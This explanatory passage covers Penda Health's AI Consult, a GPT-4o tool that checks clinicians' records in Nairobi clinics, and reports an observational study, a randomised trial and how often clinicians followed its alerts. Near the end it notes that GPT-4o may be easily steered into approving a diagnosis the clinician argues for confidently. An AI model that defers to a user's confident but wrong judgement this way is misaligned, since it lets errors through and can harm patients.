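The clinician can also make the diagnosis while the model checks for mistakes. Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, built a tool called AI Consult to do this checking. Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship.

AI Consult runs in the background and checks the record each time the clinician finishes the complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medication section. A green mark means no concern. A yellow bell marks advice that the clinician may ignore. A red alert opens a window that the clinician must read and acknowledge before continuing, but the clinician still makes the decision. In Mrs Brandt's case, a check of the notes could raise the question of recent operations before anyone had written "pneumonia" in the diagnosis field.

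Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared visits with and without the tool, across 39,849 visits and 106 clinicians. Independent physicians judged visits from the clinical documentation. The table shows the reductions in errors. The approximate error rates in the last two columns are calculated from the paper's reductions and its numbers of visits per error avoided.

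| Errors in | Relative reduction | Visits per error avoided | Rate without the tool | Rate with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 32% | 11.3 | 28% | 19% |
| Tests | 10% | 27.8 | 36% | 32% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18.1 | 35% | 29% |
| Treatment | 13% | 13.9 | 55% | 48% |

Errors fell at every stage, and most at the first, history-taking. Better histories may have prevented some later errors, but AI Consult also checked the later stages directly, and the study did not separate the two effects. The results may also be biased in the tool's favour, because it prompts clinicians to write fuller notes and the reviewers saw only the notes. Several members of the research team worked for Penda or for OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, the model behind the tool.

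In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose clinician had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients. The difference was not statistically significant.

An early version of Penda's tool checked the record when the patient left for the laboratory or the pharmacy. Backtracking was hard at that point because the clinician had usually explained the plan to the patient and was uncomfortable taking it back. Penda therefore moved the checks to when the clinician leaves each section. Red alerts for missing details of the history also appeared so often in early tests that Penda made the threshold more lenient, even though the details were reasonable to ask about. For a patient like Mrs Brandt, the more lenient threshold could remove the most useful alert.

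### The trial that followed patients

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then tested AI Consult in a randomised trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026). They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts.

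Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for the clinic and the clinical officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (95% confidence interval, 45% lower to 8% higher). The adjustment reverses the direction because the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic contributed 329 patients with the tool and only 24 without. Because the interval includes no effect, the trial leaves open whether the tool reduces treatment failure. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that any benefit is probably modest, and they found no sign that the tool harmed patients.

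The records improved again. Reviewers of 2,000 visits were more likely to consider the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had the tool. But the use of antibiotics and malaria drugs and the treatment of high blood pressure did not differ measurably. Better notes may therefore explain part of the improvement in the first study.

Patients' outcomes also had little room to improve, because treatment succeeded in 98% of both groups. About 60% of patients had a fever or an infection. A rare but dangerous error like Mrs Brandt's would hardly change the overall success rate. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes one case where the tool probably made a great difference. A clinical officer thought a four-month-old boy had a cold until she saw a yellow alert about his fast heart rate, with an instruction to check his heart. She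 heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect.

Clinicians also didn't always act on the alerts. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice from red alerts and considered 92% definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought the clinicians' response was unjustified in 71.6% of cases, so it evidently objected to many of the partial responses too. Whether a flagged error was corrected therefore depended on the clinician, and a more accurate verifier would not have solved that.

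The choice of model may also have limited the tool. AI Consult reads the clinician's notes, and GPT-4o was among the models that Lopez and colleagues found easiest to steer. If a clinician argues confidently for pneumonia in the notes, such a model may tend to give the diagnosis a green mark. A model that depends less on the clinician's opinion might catch more errors, but the trial did not compare models.

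AI Consult verifies each stage but leaves any backtracking to the clinician. The yellow alert for the boy's heart rate worked because his clinician examined him again. No trial on patients appears to have tested a system that, like ClinicalAgents, verifies its own steps and backtracks by itself.
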